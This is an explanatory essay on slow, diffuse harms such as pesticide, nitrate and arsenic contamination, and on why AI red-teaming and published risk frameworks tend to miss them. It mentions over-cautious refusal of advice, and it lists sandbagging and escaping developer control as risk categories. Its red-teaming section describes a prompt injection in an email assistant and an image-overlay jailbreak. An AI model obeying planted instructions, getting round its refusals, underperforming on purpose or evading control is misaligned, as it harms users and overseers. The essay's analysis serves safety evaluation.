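# Slow diffuse harms and why red-teaming tends to miss them

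## Slow diffuse harm, and how language models are tested for harm

Slow diffuse harm is damage that builds up over many acts, appears long after them, and falls on many people who each lose a little. The gradual pollution of groundwater by farm chemicals is a typical case. Acute harm follows soon after an act and falls heavily on identifiable people. The distinction has begun to matter for artificial intelligence because people ask language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to answer what users type) for practical advice, and bad advice can do either kind of harm. One of the main ways developers look for dangerous answers before releasing a model is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Red-teaming tends to catch acute harm and miss slow diffuse harm.

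A hypothetical farmer has aphids on a field of beans and asks a model how to spray them. One bad answer is to mix the concentrate bare-handed in a closed shed, at several times the strength on the label. A farmer who follows it is vomiting by the afternoon, and the whole family knows why. Another bad answer, which sounds competent, is to spray every ten days whether or not there are insects, and to rinse the tank on the bare ground by the yard tap. Nobody falls ill right away, but each season a little more pesticide gets into the well that the farm shares with its neighbours. Any harm to the neighbours' health would be slight and appear years later, when it would be hard to tell apart from the effects of smoking and old age.

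Most people would call the advice about the shed dangerous and the advice about the tank merely poor. Whether that ranking is right depends on how many farmers get the same advice about the tank and how many people drink the water, and a reader can't learn either number from the answer.

### Four properties

The harm in the well comes late, builds up, falls on many people, and is hard to trace to its cause. These four properties often occur together, but a harm can have some without the others, and a test that can handle one of them can still fail on another.

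Asbestos disease is a slow harm but not a diffuse one. Mesothelioma, a cancer that mostly attacks the lining of the lungs, typically appears at least 30 years after a person first breathes in the fibres. The Health and Safety Executive, Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 2,146 deaths from it in 2024 (*Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*, 2026). Most of these deaths go back to the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. A ban does little for people who have already breathed the dust, and WHO, the United Nations health agency, expects deaths to continue for many years after a country stops using the material. Yet a large share of the victims worked in identifiable trades, including carpenters, plumbers, electricians and shipyard metal plate workers. Among men born in the 1940s, past work in the building industry may account for about 46% of cases.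 The British state compensates these workers without asking them to prove fault. The harm to each victim is also severe, since the disease is almost always fatal.

The London smog of December 1952 was the reverse, fast and diffuse. It lasted five days, and London Museum's *Five days of pollution which killed 12,000* gives an estimate of 4,000 deaths in that time. In a city of roughly eight million, that is a risk of about one in 2,000 for the average resident. Age and weak lungs raised the risk, but nobody could have predicted exactly who would die. Christopher Klein, writing for the History Channel, recounts that Londoners realised how deadly the smog had been only when undertakers began to run out of coffins. Some of the harm was slower, because later deaths bring the estimated toll to 12,000. The smog also shows an ambiguity in the phrase "each loses a little", which for the neighbours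 at the well could mean either a small, certain loss or, as in London, a small chance of dying.

Small harms can add up to a large one even when each is immediate and its cause is known. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum describes how the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland between 1950 and 1970, as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses, one at a time. Each conversion destroyed its piece of marsh immediately and visibly, and presumably somebody knew who had done it. The total loss was large because there were so many conversions.

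Mesothelioma also shows how hard it can be to trace a harm to its source, and the difficulty varies from patient to patient even though the disease and the delay are the same. The Health and Safety Executive warns that attributing a particular case to work is less certain where the exposure was low or the job was not a classic asbestos trade. One British study suggested that only about a third of the cases among women in the 2000s came from handling asbestos at work or from exposure at home, such as living with someone who handled it. Much of the rest probably came from fibres in the buildings where a whole generation lived and worked. A retired teacher with mesothelioma can list the schools where she worked but, unlike a carpenter, can't identify the exposure that caused it.

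The shared well case has all four properties, and each one blocks a different way of noticing the damage. The harm is delayed, so a developer cannot find it by releasing a model and waiting a few months for bad news. It builds up over many answers, so an expert who reads any one of them closely will find almost no harm in it. It is spread across many people, so there is no obvious victim. It is also hard to trace, so people are unlikely to complain, since a neighbour with slightly worse health thirty years later has no reason to think of a chatbot. The usual ways of learning from mistakes therefore help little, and somebody has to estimate the harm beforehand.

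### Kahn, Odum and Nixon

Economists and ecologists described how small decisions can add up to harm long before language models existed. Alfred Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, began with how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway, a story that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. The train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so travellers took a car, bus or plane when they could and counted on the train for the bad days. Ticket sales no longer covered the cost, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay. Each traveller had only been deciding how to make a single trip, but the railway had to decide whether to run the train at all, and its ticket sales understated how much people wanted the service. Kahn's general point is that a hundred customers who each choose x would not necessarily have voted for a hundred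 x if asked. He proposed that the market had failed the residents if, together, they would have pledged more each year to keep the train than they spent on tickets.

Odum applied the argument to the environment, where it fits even better. Nobody chose to dry out the Florida Everglades, but people kept adding drainage canals, roads, and wells for Miami's drinking water. His other cases include the misuse of groundwater and the effects of persistent pesticides, as in the example of the farmer's well. He argued that the pattern lasts because politicians find it easier to rule on a single tract of land than on a region, and because scientists win grants and tenure by solving small problems.

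The parts of the concept about time and attention come from the literary scholar Rob Nixon's *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). He defines slow violence as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space", and argues that people usually don't see it as violence. By the time the casualties appear, the cause has been forgotten and nobody is counting them, which weakens any legal claim. Slow violence overlaps with slow diffuse harm, but the two are not the same. Some victims of slow violence lose everything, such as the Marshall Islanders, whose home the United States used for 67 nuclear tests in the 1940s and 1950s. The word "violence" is also too accusatory for a model that gives mediocre advice about aphids.

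Advice from a language model also differs from Kahn's story in one encouraging way. The Ithaca travellers decided separately, and none of them could see the total. When thousands of farmers put similar questions to the same model, they get similar answers from one source. The developer is in a position similar to the railway's, since it alone can make a single decision that covers all the small ones. In principle, it could assess the combined effect of the answers, though its tests may not do so.

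### How developers test a language model

A test starts from a threat model, the set of harms, users and situations that the testers assume. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the five parts of the threat model that Microsoft's red team uses: the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the actor's techniques, the weakness that lets those techniques work, and the impact. In one of the paper's examples, the system is an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys them and shows the user a malicious link. The scammer is the actor, and the weakness is the model's trouble telling its instructions apart from the text it is processing. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

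The testers then try to cause the failure. Some methods take skill, but many are simple. When the Microsoft team typed a request for illegal content into a model that accepted both images and text, the model usually refused, but it often complied when they placed the same request over an image. Other testers rephrase the request, play a role, or lead up to the request over several turns. Software can now generate and send such prompts in bulk.

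A judge then decides which answers are harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a smaller program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers both provoked the model and assessed its answers. Language models have since taken over much of the judging. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that they do well at simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team had to call in experts. Like medical advice, pesticide advice surely takes specialised knowledge to assess.

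A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of marking the answers, so that anyone can put two models through it and compare them. The score is often an attack success rate:

attack success rate = answers the judge counts as harmful ÷ prompts sent

If a tester sends 500 prompts and the judge marks 20 of the answers as harmful, the failure rate is 4%. This rate is easy to compute and compare, but it doesn't measure how much damage each failure would do.

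Red-teaming and benchmarking overlap in practice, and people often confuse them, but Bullwinkel and colleagues insist on the difference. A benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, but its discoveries can become new benchmarks. Until a tester thinks of a particular slow diffuse harm and writes prompts about it, no benchmark will include it, and models will pass whether or not they contribute to it.

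Even a good red-teaming exercise can prove only that a weakness exists, never that none does, as CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Most exercises also test the model by itself, without examining the downstream consequences of its output. CSET reasonably attributes this to testers' limited time, but a harm such as a contaminated well occurs far downstream.

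### From war games to chatbots

Some of this narrowness comes from the method's origins. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues credit the United States military and say red stood for the Soviet Union. In both accounts, an organisation assigned some of its own people to play the enemy and look for gaps in its defences. The National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and companies later hired "tiger teams" to break into their networks. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, tried to make the largest language models produce harmful content.

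Along with its name, red-teaming inherited a picture of harm in which an enemy has a goal and the defences give way at a particular moment. The farmer has no hostile goal, and there is no such moment at the well. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that most AI safety research assumes the user means harm, although the same harmful output is probably worse when it reaches someone who never asked for it. Their own threat model allows for a user who means no harm. Majumdar and colleagues go further and argue that red-teaming was always meant to question a plan's assumptions, and that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in the model. If they are right, the method itself does not exclude harms like the one at the well.

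One of the Microsoft cases suggests as much. In that red-team exercise, the testers wanted to know whether an image generator reproduced stereotypes about men and women. They wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's sex, such as a secretary talking to a boss, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the pictures by hand. No single picture of a male boss is objectionable. The harm, if there is one, lies in the proportion across all 50, so the testers had to count. Estimating pesticide in groundwater is still a very different task, because damage to a well doesn't appear in a model's text the way a stereotype appears in a set of pictures.

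### Weighing the two answers

Testers have limited hours, so they have to weigh slow diffuse harm against acute harm. Too much caution also does harm, because farmers will lose crops if a model hedges every remark about spraying. There is a decent case for the current focus on acute harm. A poisoning is certain, severe and plainly the fault of the advice, whereas the pesticide in the well might have got there anyway, through a neighbour's tip or the farmer's own routine. Pesticides also have regulators, and a software company may be badly placed to do their job. The case against this focus is that many people get their advice from the same model. A regulator sees the product and its label, but only the developer can see what the model tells everyone who asks.

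Which of two harms is worse can depend on how they are weighed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the advice about the shed kills one farmer, who loses forty years of life, and the advice about the tank takes one day of healthy life from each of 10,000 people, thirty years from now. Ten thousand days is about 27 years, so the shed advice is worse if the lost time is simply added up. With 20,000 people, the total is about 55 years and the tank advice is worse. But the shed advice is still worse for anyone who counts a day lost thirty years from now as half a day lost today, or who thinks that no number of lost days can add up to a death.

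## How ordinary advice damages soil, water and health over time

The farmer who rinses the spray tank by the yard tap does harm only if the pesticide reaches the well before it breaks down, somebody drinks the water, and the dose is large enough, over enough years, to affect that person's health. Each step takes time, and the process can stop at any of them, so the same advice may cause no harm on one farm and serious harm on another.

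### From the recommendation to the illness

Advice can do damage only if people follow it, and they are most likely to follow it when it works. Wyckhuys (2025), in *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection*, describes a farm adviser built on a GPT language model that raises Kenyan farmers' yields 1.4 to 1.9 times for about US$1.50 a season. The same adviser promotes insecticide-coated seed and overhead sprays of neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide known for harming bees. Wyckhuys considers both a clear departure from best practice. But farmers see the extra yield at harvest, which gives them good reason to recommend the adviser to their neighbours.

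Some of what the farmer applies then leaves the field. Wind carries off droplets (drift), rain washes residues over the surface into streams (run-off), and water sinking through the soil carries dissolved chemicals towards the groundwater (leaching). Drift takes minutes and run-off can follow the next storm, but leaching can take decades. If water sinks one metre a year, it takes twenty years to reach groundwater twenty metres down, and may then take several more to travel sideways to a well.

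How much of the chemical survives the journey depends on its half-life, the time in which half of it breaks down or disappears. The half-life also determines how far repeated doses build up. If a farmer applies a dose D once a year, and a fraction r of whatever is in the soil survives each year, then just after the nth application the soil holds

D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If a substance applied once a year has a half-life of one month, almost none of it is left when the next dose is applied. With a half-life of one year, the soil never holds more than two doses. With a half-life of fifty years, the soil holds about 17.6 doses after the twentieth application, and half of that will still be there fifty years after the farmer stops.

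People then take in the chemical with their water or food, and may become ill only after a further delay, the latency of the disease. A substance can do cumulative damage without building up in the body. Arsenic leaves quickly in urine, yet Smith, Lingas and Rahman (2000) explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* that the risk of disease depends on the total amount a person has swallowed over the years. Skin lesions typically appear after about ten years and skin cancer after more than twenty. The effect on one person may also be too small to notice, such as the few IQ points a child may lose from exposure to organophosphate insecticides.

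These delays add up. If a chemical takes twenty years to reach a well and the disease takes another twenty to develop, the first patient falls ill forty years after the first bad piece of advice. Correcting the advice in year thirty does not stop the chemical already on its way to the well. Each step can be estimated separately, which helps anyone trying to turn the chain into a test score.

### Chlordecone in Guadeloupe and Martinique

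Chlordecone is an insecticide that hardly breaks down. The French agriculture ministry licensed it against the banana weevil, a beetle whose larvae bore into the base of the plant, and banana growers on the two Caribbean islands used about 300 tonnes of it. *Microbial Transformation of Chlordecone and Two Transformation Products* gives the official periods of use as 1972 to 1978 and 1981 to 1993. Growers followed modest-sounding instructions to spread 1.5 grams at the foot of each plant two or three times a year, which *Evidence for extensive anaerobic dechlorination and transformation of the pesticide chlordecone* converts to 3 kilograms per hectare per year.

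By 1981 there was plenty of reason to stop using chlordecone. In 1975, workers at a chlordecone factory in Hopewell, Virginia, developed tremors, slurred speech, memory loss and low sperm counts, and the United States banned the product the following year. Also in 1975, a researcher reported residues in West Indian soils and in rivers beside the banana fields. A detailed survey in 1980 found chlordecone in the islands' wild birds, fish and shellfish, more often and at higher concentrations than any other chlorinated chemical. *Chlordecone exposure and adverse effects in French West Indies populations* (Multigner, Kadhel and colleagues, 2015) recounts these warnings and adds that the authorities and the public grasped the extent of the pollution only in 1999, after routine testing under the European Union's drinking water rules found concentrations as high as 10 micrograms per litre, compared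 with a European limit of 0.1 for a single pesticide.

The soil will stay polluted for between a few decades and about 500 years, depending on its type. In people, chlordecone has a half-life of about 131 days, according to *Chlordecone exposure in women and time to pregnancy*. Without further exposure, the level in a banana worker's blood when spraying ended in 1993 would have fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of that by 1998. But when researchers took blood from 100 men in Guadeloupe in 1998, they found chlordecone in 88% of them, so the men must still have been taking it in. The median was 6.3 micrograms per litre in banana workers and 5.5 in men who worked outside farming. Chlordecone had spread from the plantations to nearly everyone through food and water.

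None of these men had symptoms like those of the Hopewell workers, which appeared at around 1,000 micrograms per litre, and the same study found no effect on fertility. The evidence of harm comes from comparing large groups. Multigner and colleagues describe a study of 1,068 pregnant women in which those in the second-highest fifth of exposure had about three times the risk of a premature birth, and those in the highest fifth about twice. Babies with more chlordecone in their umbilical cord blood did slightly worse on tests of memory and fine movement. In another study, of 623 men with prostate cancer and 671 without, the men with the most chlordecone in their blood had 1.77 times the odds of the disease.

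I would not lean too hard on any one of these numbers.

The premature-birth risk does not rise steadily with exposure. The cancer study is weaker still, because it relies on a blood test that mostly reflects what a man has eaten in recent months. The test indicates his exposure decades earlier only if his diet has changed little. But several separate studies point towards harm, and exposure continues. *Public health and chronic low chlordecone exposures in Guadeloupe; Part 2* reports that up to 18.5% of children aged three to five in Martinique took in more than the dose regulators consider safe, against 1.3% of adults in Guadeloupe. Inspectors take contaminated food off the market, but they cannot control what families grow in their own gardens.

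A check at the time could have caught the harm, because two researchers made one. Anyone renewing the licence in 1981 only had to ask how long the chemical lasts in soil and who drinks the water downstream.

### Nitrogen in the Mississippi basin

Nitrogen fertiliser is a harder case, because the basic advice to use it is sound. Fertiliser dealers and the advisory services of American universities recommended application rates that would give a good yield, and farmers who followed them grew more food. But crops don't take up all the nitrogen. Some of the surplus stays in the soil's organic matter, and some leaches out as nitrate, which can get into wells. As early as 1945, Hunter Comly, a doctor in Iowa, linked nitrate in farm wells to a blood disorder that turns babies blue.

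The damage downstream took longer to attract attention. Nitrogen from Midwestern farms feeds algae in the Gulf of Mexico, and when the algae die, their decay uses up the oxygen in the water. Scientists have surveyed the resulting dead zone regularly since 1985. In 2017 it covered more than 22,000 square kilometres, about the size of New Jersey, according to the University of Waterloo's *Big changes may be needed to improve Gulf of Mexico*.

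*Legacy nitrogen may prevent achievement of water quality goals* (Van Meter, Van Cappellen and Basu, 2018) models how nitrogen moves through soil and groundwater to the sea. In its simulations, more than half of the nitrogen now reaching the Gulf entered the soil over thirty years ago. Even if crops took up all the fertiliser applied from now on, the river's nitrogen load would take decades to fall by the target of about 60%.

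Ballard, Michalak and colleagues (2019) objected that the records can't support such a precise conclusion. They predicted the river's yearly nitrogen load using only recent rainfall and the total nitrogen surplus over some number of past years. Totals over anywhere from 4 to 28 years could fit the data at least as well as the full model. They also pointed out that many Midwestern fields have buried drainage pipes, which carry nitrate to streams without the long stay in the soil that the model assumes. Van Meter, Van Cappellen and Basu (2019), in *Response to Comment*, answered that such a simple calculation leaves out how river basins work, and that other evidence points to delays of decades.

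The disagreement is hard to settle because nitrogen use in the basin has mostly risen or held steady. Suppose inputs rise by b kilograms every year and the river responds after an average delay of m years. The load in the river then follows today's input minus b × m, which climbs at the same rate whether m is 4 or 28. The delay changes only the height of the line, which a modeller can adjust in fitting. Short and long delays predict different trends only when farmers cut back, and across the basin as a whole they haven't done so.

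Checking the advice would have been easier than forecasting its effects on the Gulf. An adviser can subtract the nitrogen in the harvested crop from the nitrogen applied to find how much stays in the field or escapes. This calculation can't predict when the surplus will reach the sea, but recommending a lower rate reduces the surplus whichever side is right about the delay. Ballard and colleagues themselves insist that the uncertainty is no reason to wait.

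### Tube wells in Bangladesh

In the 1970s, UNICEF and Bangladesh's Department of Public Health Engineering set out to stop people drinking from ponds, because pond water carried bacteria that killed infants. The alternative was the tube well, a pipe five centimetres wide with a hand pump on top, which draws much cleaner water from underground. Families liked the wells so much that they bought millions of their own. Infant mortality fell from 151 per thousand in 1960 to 83 in 1996. *Toxic torts*, by Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, credits the wells with at least part of the fall, though how much is uncertain.

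Many of the wells also brought up arsenic, which occurs naturally in the sediment and has no taste or smell. An article in The Independent defending UNICEF explains that water tests in the 1970s covered bacteria, iron and chloride, and that nobody in the field thought a test for arsenic necessary. A critic quoted in The Daily Star (2002) replies that UNICEF "forgot about the Taiwan experience". The critic has a point, because researchers in Taiwan had linked arsenic in well water to skin cancer by 1968, and WHO had published a limit for arsenic in drinking water in 1958. UNICEF's defenders are right that nobody had found arsenic under Bangladesh, but nobody had tested the water there for it.

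A small survey in the 1970s would probably have found the arsenic. In a national survey published in 2000, a quarter of the wells exceeded Bangladesh's arsenic limit of 50 micrograms per litre. If the groundwater was much the same in the 1970s, a random sample of twenty wells from across the country would have had a 99.7% chance of including at least one above the limit (1 − 0.75²⁰).

There was a second chance to detect the arsenic. In 1983 K.C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first patients with skin lesions caused by arsenic, and by 1987 some of the patients came from Bangladesh. British geologists surveyed Bangladeshi groundwater in 1992 and tested it for 31 elements, but not for arsenic, as Casemine's *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council* records. Tests confirmed arsenic in Bangladesh's wells the following year. A villager with arsenic poisoning sued the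 geologists' parent body and lost in the House of Lords in 2006. According to *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, one difficulty for his claim was showing that it was negligent not to question the "current orthodoxy" that arsenic tests were unnecessary. That may be a fair standard for a court, but a safety test that accepts the current orthodoxy will miss this kind of harm.

#### How many people, and how many deaths

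The most common figure for people exposed to arsenic is 35 to 77 million, but Smith and colleagues used it for everyone living in regions where some wells contained arsenic. *Arsenic in tube well water in Bangladesh* (Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng, 2012) used 2009 tests of household drinking water to estimate that about 20 million people drank water above the national limit, and about 45 million drank water above WHO's stricter guideline of 10 micrograms per litre.

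The best-known evidence on deaths comes from HEALS, a long-running study of adults in the district of Araihazar. Argos, Kalra and colleagues (2010), in *Arsenic exposure from drinking water, and all-cause and chronic-disease mortalities in Bangladesh*, followed 11,746 people from 2000–2002 to 2009, during which 407 died. After adjusting for age, smoking and other differences, they compared death rates with those of people whose wells held 10 micrograms or less:

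| Arsenic in well water (micrograms per litre) | Deaths | Death rate relative to the lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 77 | 1 |
| 10.1–50 | 94 | 1.34 |
| 50.1–150 | 101 | 1.09 |
| 150.1–864 | 135 | 1.68 |

To estimate how many deaths arsenic caused, the researchers divided each group's share of the deaths by its relative death rate, which gives the share that would have occurred anyway. Those shares add up to about 79%, leaving 21% of all deaths attributable to arsenic. No family could have seen this for itself, because the difference between the highest and lowest groups, before adjustment, was about three deaths a year per thousand people.

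The 21% is probably too high. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, point out that the clean wells in Araihazar tend to be in richer villages, where people would live longer anyway. Flanagan and colleagues also call the jump to 1.34 in the second group, followed by a drop to 1.09, implausible. They based their national estimate on a larger study of 115,903 people elsewhere in the country, and estimated nearly 43,000 deaths a year, or 5.6% of all deaths.

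Later results from HEALS make it harder to attribute the whole effect to wealth. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) summarises a comparison between villagers whose exposure fell as they switched to safer wells and those whose exposure stayed high, with deaths tracked to 2022. People whose exposure went from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose exposure stayed high, and did about as well as people whose exposure had always been low. The researchers adjusted for education, smoking and similar factors, but those who switched may still have differed in other ways. In 2010 Argos and colleagues had found that changes in exposure had little effect over two to four years, so anyone judging the safer wells on those early results would have concluded that they made little difference.

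#### The cost of telling people to stop

From 1999 the government and its donors tested around five million wells, painted the unsafe ones red, and urged families to stop drinking from them. About a fifth of the population changed its water source. Some went to deep wells, which usually contain little arsenic, but others went back to surface water or carried water home from a distance and stored it, which can let bacteria in.

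Buchmann and colleagues compared child mortality between families in the same village whose wells did and did not contain arsenic, which varies almost at random from one backyard to the next. Before the campaign, child mortality was nearly the same in both groups. Afterwards, it was 46% higher among families who had been told to switch. They found no measurable increase where deep wells were plentiful nearby, which strongly suggests that the replacement water caused the increase elsewhere.

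They also found no measurable effect of arsenic on adult life expectancy, and suggested that young children, at least, might be better off drinking from the shallow wells. I find the argument about children much stronger than the one about adults, because arsenic cancers can take decades to appear and the HEALS follow-up is far longer than theirs.

 

Refusing to recommend tube wells in the 1970s would have left infants drinking from ponds, and telling families to abandon the wells in 1999 exposed some infants to the same danger again. A language model can do the same kind of harm if it declines to advise on wells, or warns people against using one without naming a safe alternative nearby. Better advice was available in both decades, namely to test the well and, if it failed, to find or build a safe one close to home. Flanagan and colleagues report that a later UNICEF programme provided safe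 water in contaminated areas for about US$11 per person.

### Early warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected similar histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, industrial chemicals and overfishing, and traces when someone first gave a credible warning and what the authorities then did. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the damage from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. The agency found that warnings often came early but didn't reach or persuade the people who could act on them. It recommended long-term monitoring and a deliberate search for blind spots in the science.

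Chlordecone fits that pattern closely, since the measurements of 1975 and 1980 changed nothing. In Bangladesh, the warning came from a skin clinic across the border, while the people responsible for the wells were testing for bacteria. Both cases suggest that testers should look for evidence outside their own field, especially in places where the same substance has already harmed people.

In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had cited as false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. One of the four was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In most of the other 84, the risk was real, the science remained unsettled, or regulators had never acted on the alarm. These results lessen the worry that anyone who heeds every early warning will ban many harmless things.

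This is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, because the examples were their own. It can't show what share of all warnings are false, because people forget most warnings that come to nothing and never list them. A true alarm also doesn't guarantee a good response. The arsenic in Bangladesh was real, but children still died because of what their families drank instead of the contaminated water.

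## How harms get onto the list that is tested

British geologists tested Bangladesh's groundwater for 31 elements and missed the arsenic because it was not one of them. Measuring those elements more carefully would not have revealed it. Safety tests of language models have the same weakness, because testers choose a threat model before they start and then look only for the harms in it.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this weakness the "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the people the testers had in mind and the people the system reaches. Cryptography had the same problem. Academic cryptographers had spent about two decades checking the mathematics of their systems when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Thieves exploited faulty installation and careless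 procedures, which the cryptographers had not been studying.

Software finds more failures than human red-teamers for less money when the list of harms is fixed, but Gaikwad disputes that it can therefore replace them. A program that rewrites the same bomb-making request a thousand ways cannot discover that the list should have included well water. Gaikwad also put 75 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in English and in five other languages. A second model judged the answers and marked none as unsafe in English but 35 of 375 in the other languages, so an English-only test would have found no failures. The sample is small, and no native speakers checked the labels.

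Gaikwad measured the coverage gap across languages and regions, but the argument extends fairly naturally to time. Testers usually think about the user and anyone the user might soon hurt. They tend to leave out the neighbours who will drink from the farmer's well in thirty years, just as an English benchmark leaves out Yoruba speakers.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Some developers publish their rules for choosing which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) explains how the company decides which dangerous abilities to measure before it releases a model. It lists three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be added as a fourth, an ability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

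Two cases show how these rules treat slow harm. In one, a model keeps recommending a persistent pesticide such as chlordecone. In the other, it recommends more nitrogen than the crop can take up, and the surplus leaches into wells as nitrate.

A risk is plausible if somebody can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm. Both cases probably meet this standard, because researchers have traced chlordecone from the plantations into people's blood, and doctors have linked nitrate in wells to illness in babies.

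The "measurable" criterion is harder to meet. OpenAI must be able to build or borrow a test whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. A tester can count how often a model recommends spraying, but the damage also depends on the soil, the depth of the groundwater and the number of people who drink it, none of which appears in the model's answer. Nitrogen is easier because the tester can calculate the surplus, but the same surplus does more damage above a village well than on a field far from any drinking water. OpenAI would probably reject the pesticide on this criterion, and it could reasonably reject the nitrate too.

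OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition has no time limit, so deaths spread over decades count in principle. But a small risk to each person causes thousands of deaths only in a large population. If a pesticide raises each drinker's risk of a fatal illness by one in 10,000, 20 million people have to drink it before it kills 2,000. Guadeloupe and Martinique together have fewer than a million inhabitants, so the same risk would kill fewer than 100 people there. Other slow harms easily meet the definition. By Flanagan and colleagues' estimate, arsenic in Bangladesh does so every year.

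Both cases fail the "net new" criterion, which excludes any outcome that people could already bring about, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. The banana growers and the Midwestern farmers did their damage without any AI. The best reply is that AI makes bad advice much cheaper to spread. The Kenyan adviser that Wyckhuys describes reaches smallholders for far less than a government would pay to send each of them an agronomist. This argument is reasonable, but its proponents would have to show that the *damage* reaches a scale that older kinds of advice could not have reached, and those have already done damage on a large scale.

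Slow harms can still meet the next criterion, which requires a harm to be either felt immediately or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Chlordecone has a good claim to being inevitable, since some of the soil will stay polluted for centuries. Nitrate has a weaker claim, because the load in a river eventually falls if farmers cut back, and a family can drink from another well in the meantime. Arsenic's claim is weaker still, because switching to a safer well seems to undo much of the risk. Chlordecone therefore fits the criterion better than arsenic, even though its death toll is uncertain and arsenic is the deadliest slow harm in the previous section.

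The wording also doesn't specify when a slow harm is realized. The harm must be immediate or inevitable "once realized", but a pollutant's harm could be realized when it enters the soil or when the first patient falls ill. Chlordecone's harm was already close to irremediable in the 1970s if soil contamination counts. If someone must fall ill first, the harm may never have a date, because no doctor can say which cancers chlordecone caused.

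OpenAI describes its process as a holistic assessment, so it need not apply the criteria mechanically. It promoted AI self-improvement to a Tracked Category partly because the risk is potentially irremediable, although the immediate danger is a sudden acceleration of research, and any deaths would come later and indirectly. The company also has Research Categories for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. A slow harm could be added to this list, which currently covers long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

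Bad farm advice also doesn't fit the framework well because the framework tracks capabilities that models gain as they improve, and telling a farmer to overspray is a mistake. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but farmers will also trust them more, so each remaining mistake may affect more fields.

Persuasion is a diffuse risk that OpenAI removed from its framework under such rules. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It did not say which criterion persuasion had failed. A risk that leaves the framework may still be managed, but the framework no longer requires OpenAI to measure it against a threshold before release.

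### Fifty deaths in a single incident

OpenAI wrote its later *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and it still uses the older framework alongside it. The new framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses "arising from a single incident".

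The new threshold is fifty rather than thousands, but it still excludes slow harm because the deaths must come from a single incident. Suppose a model's advice on pesticides causes one extra death in each of sixty villages over twenty years. The total exceeds fifty, but no single incident killed more than one person, and nobody could say in which week any of the victims was poisoned.

California's SB 53, reproduced in the online AI legislation archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder,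 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

This list of routes excludes harm from bad advice, whether the harm is fast or slow. If a model told a farming cooperative to mix two chemicals in a closed barn and sixty people died that afternoon, the deaths would be acute, countable and part of one incident, but the law's definition would probably not cover them. No one built a weapon, the model committed no crime on its own, and nobody lost control of it. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as most spraying advice is.

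An earlier draft was looser about how the harm could arise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the July 2025 text, the harm could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it had to affect more than 100 people. A lawyer might have argued that years of similar answers were a course of conduct, so the wording could have covered harm that accumulates. It would still have done little for the farmer's neighbours, because the draft required a dangerous capability from a list much like the final one. The legislature dropped the wording when it halved the number of victims required.

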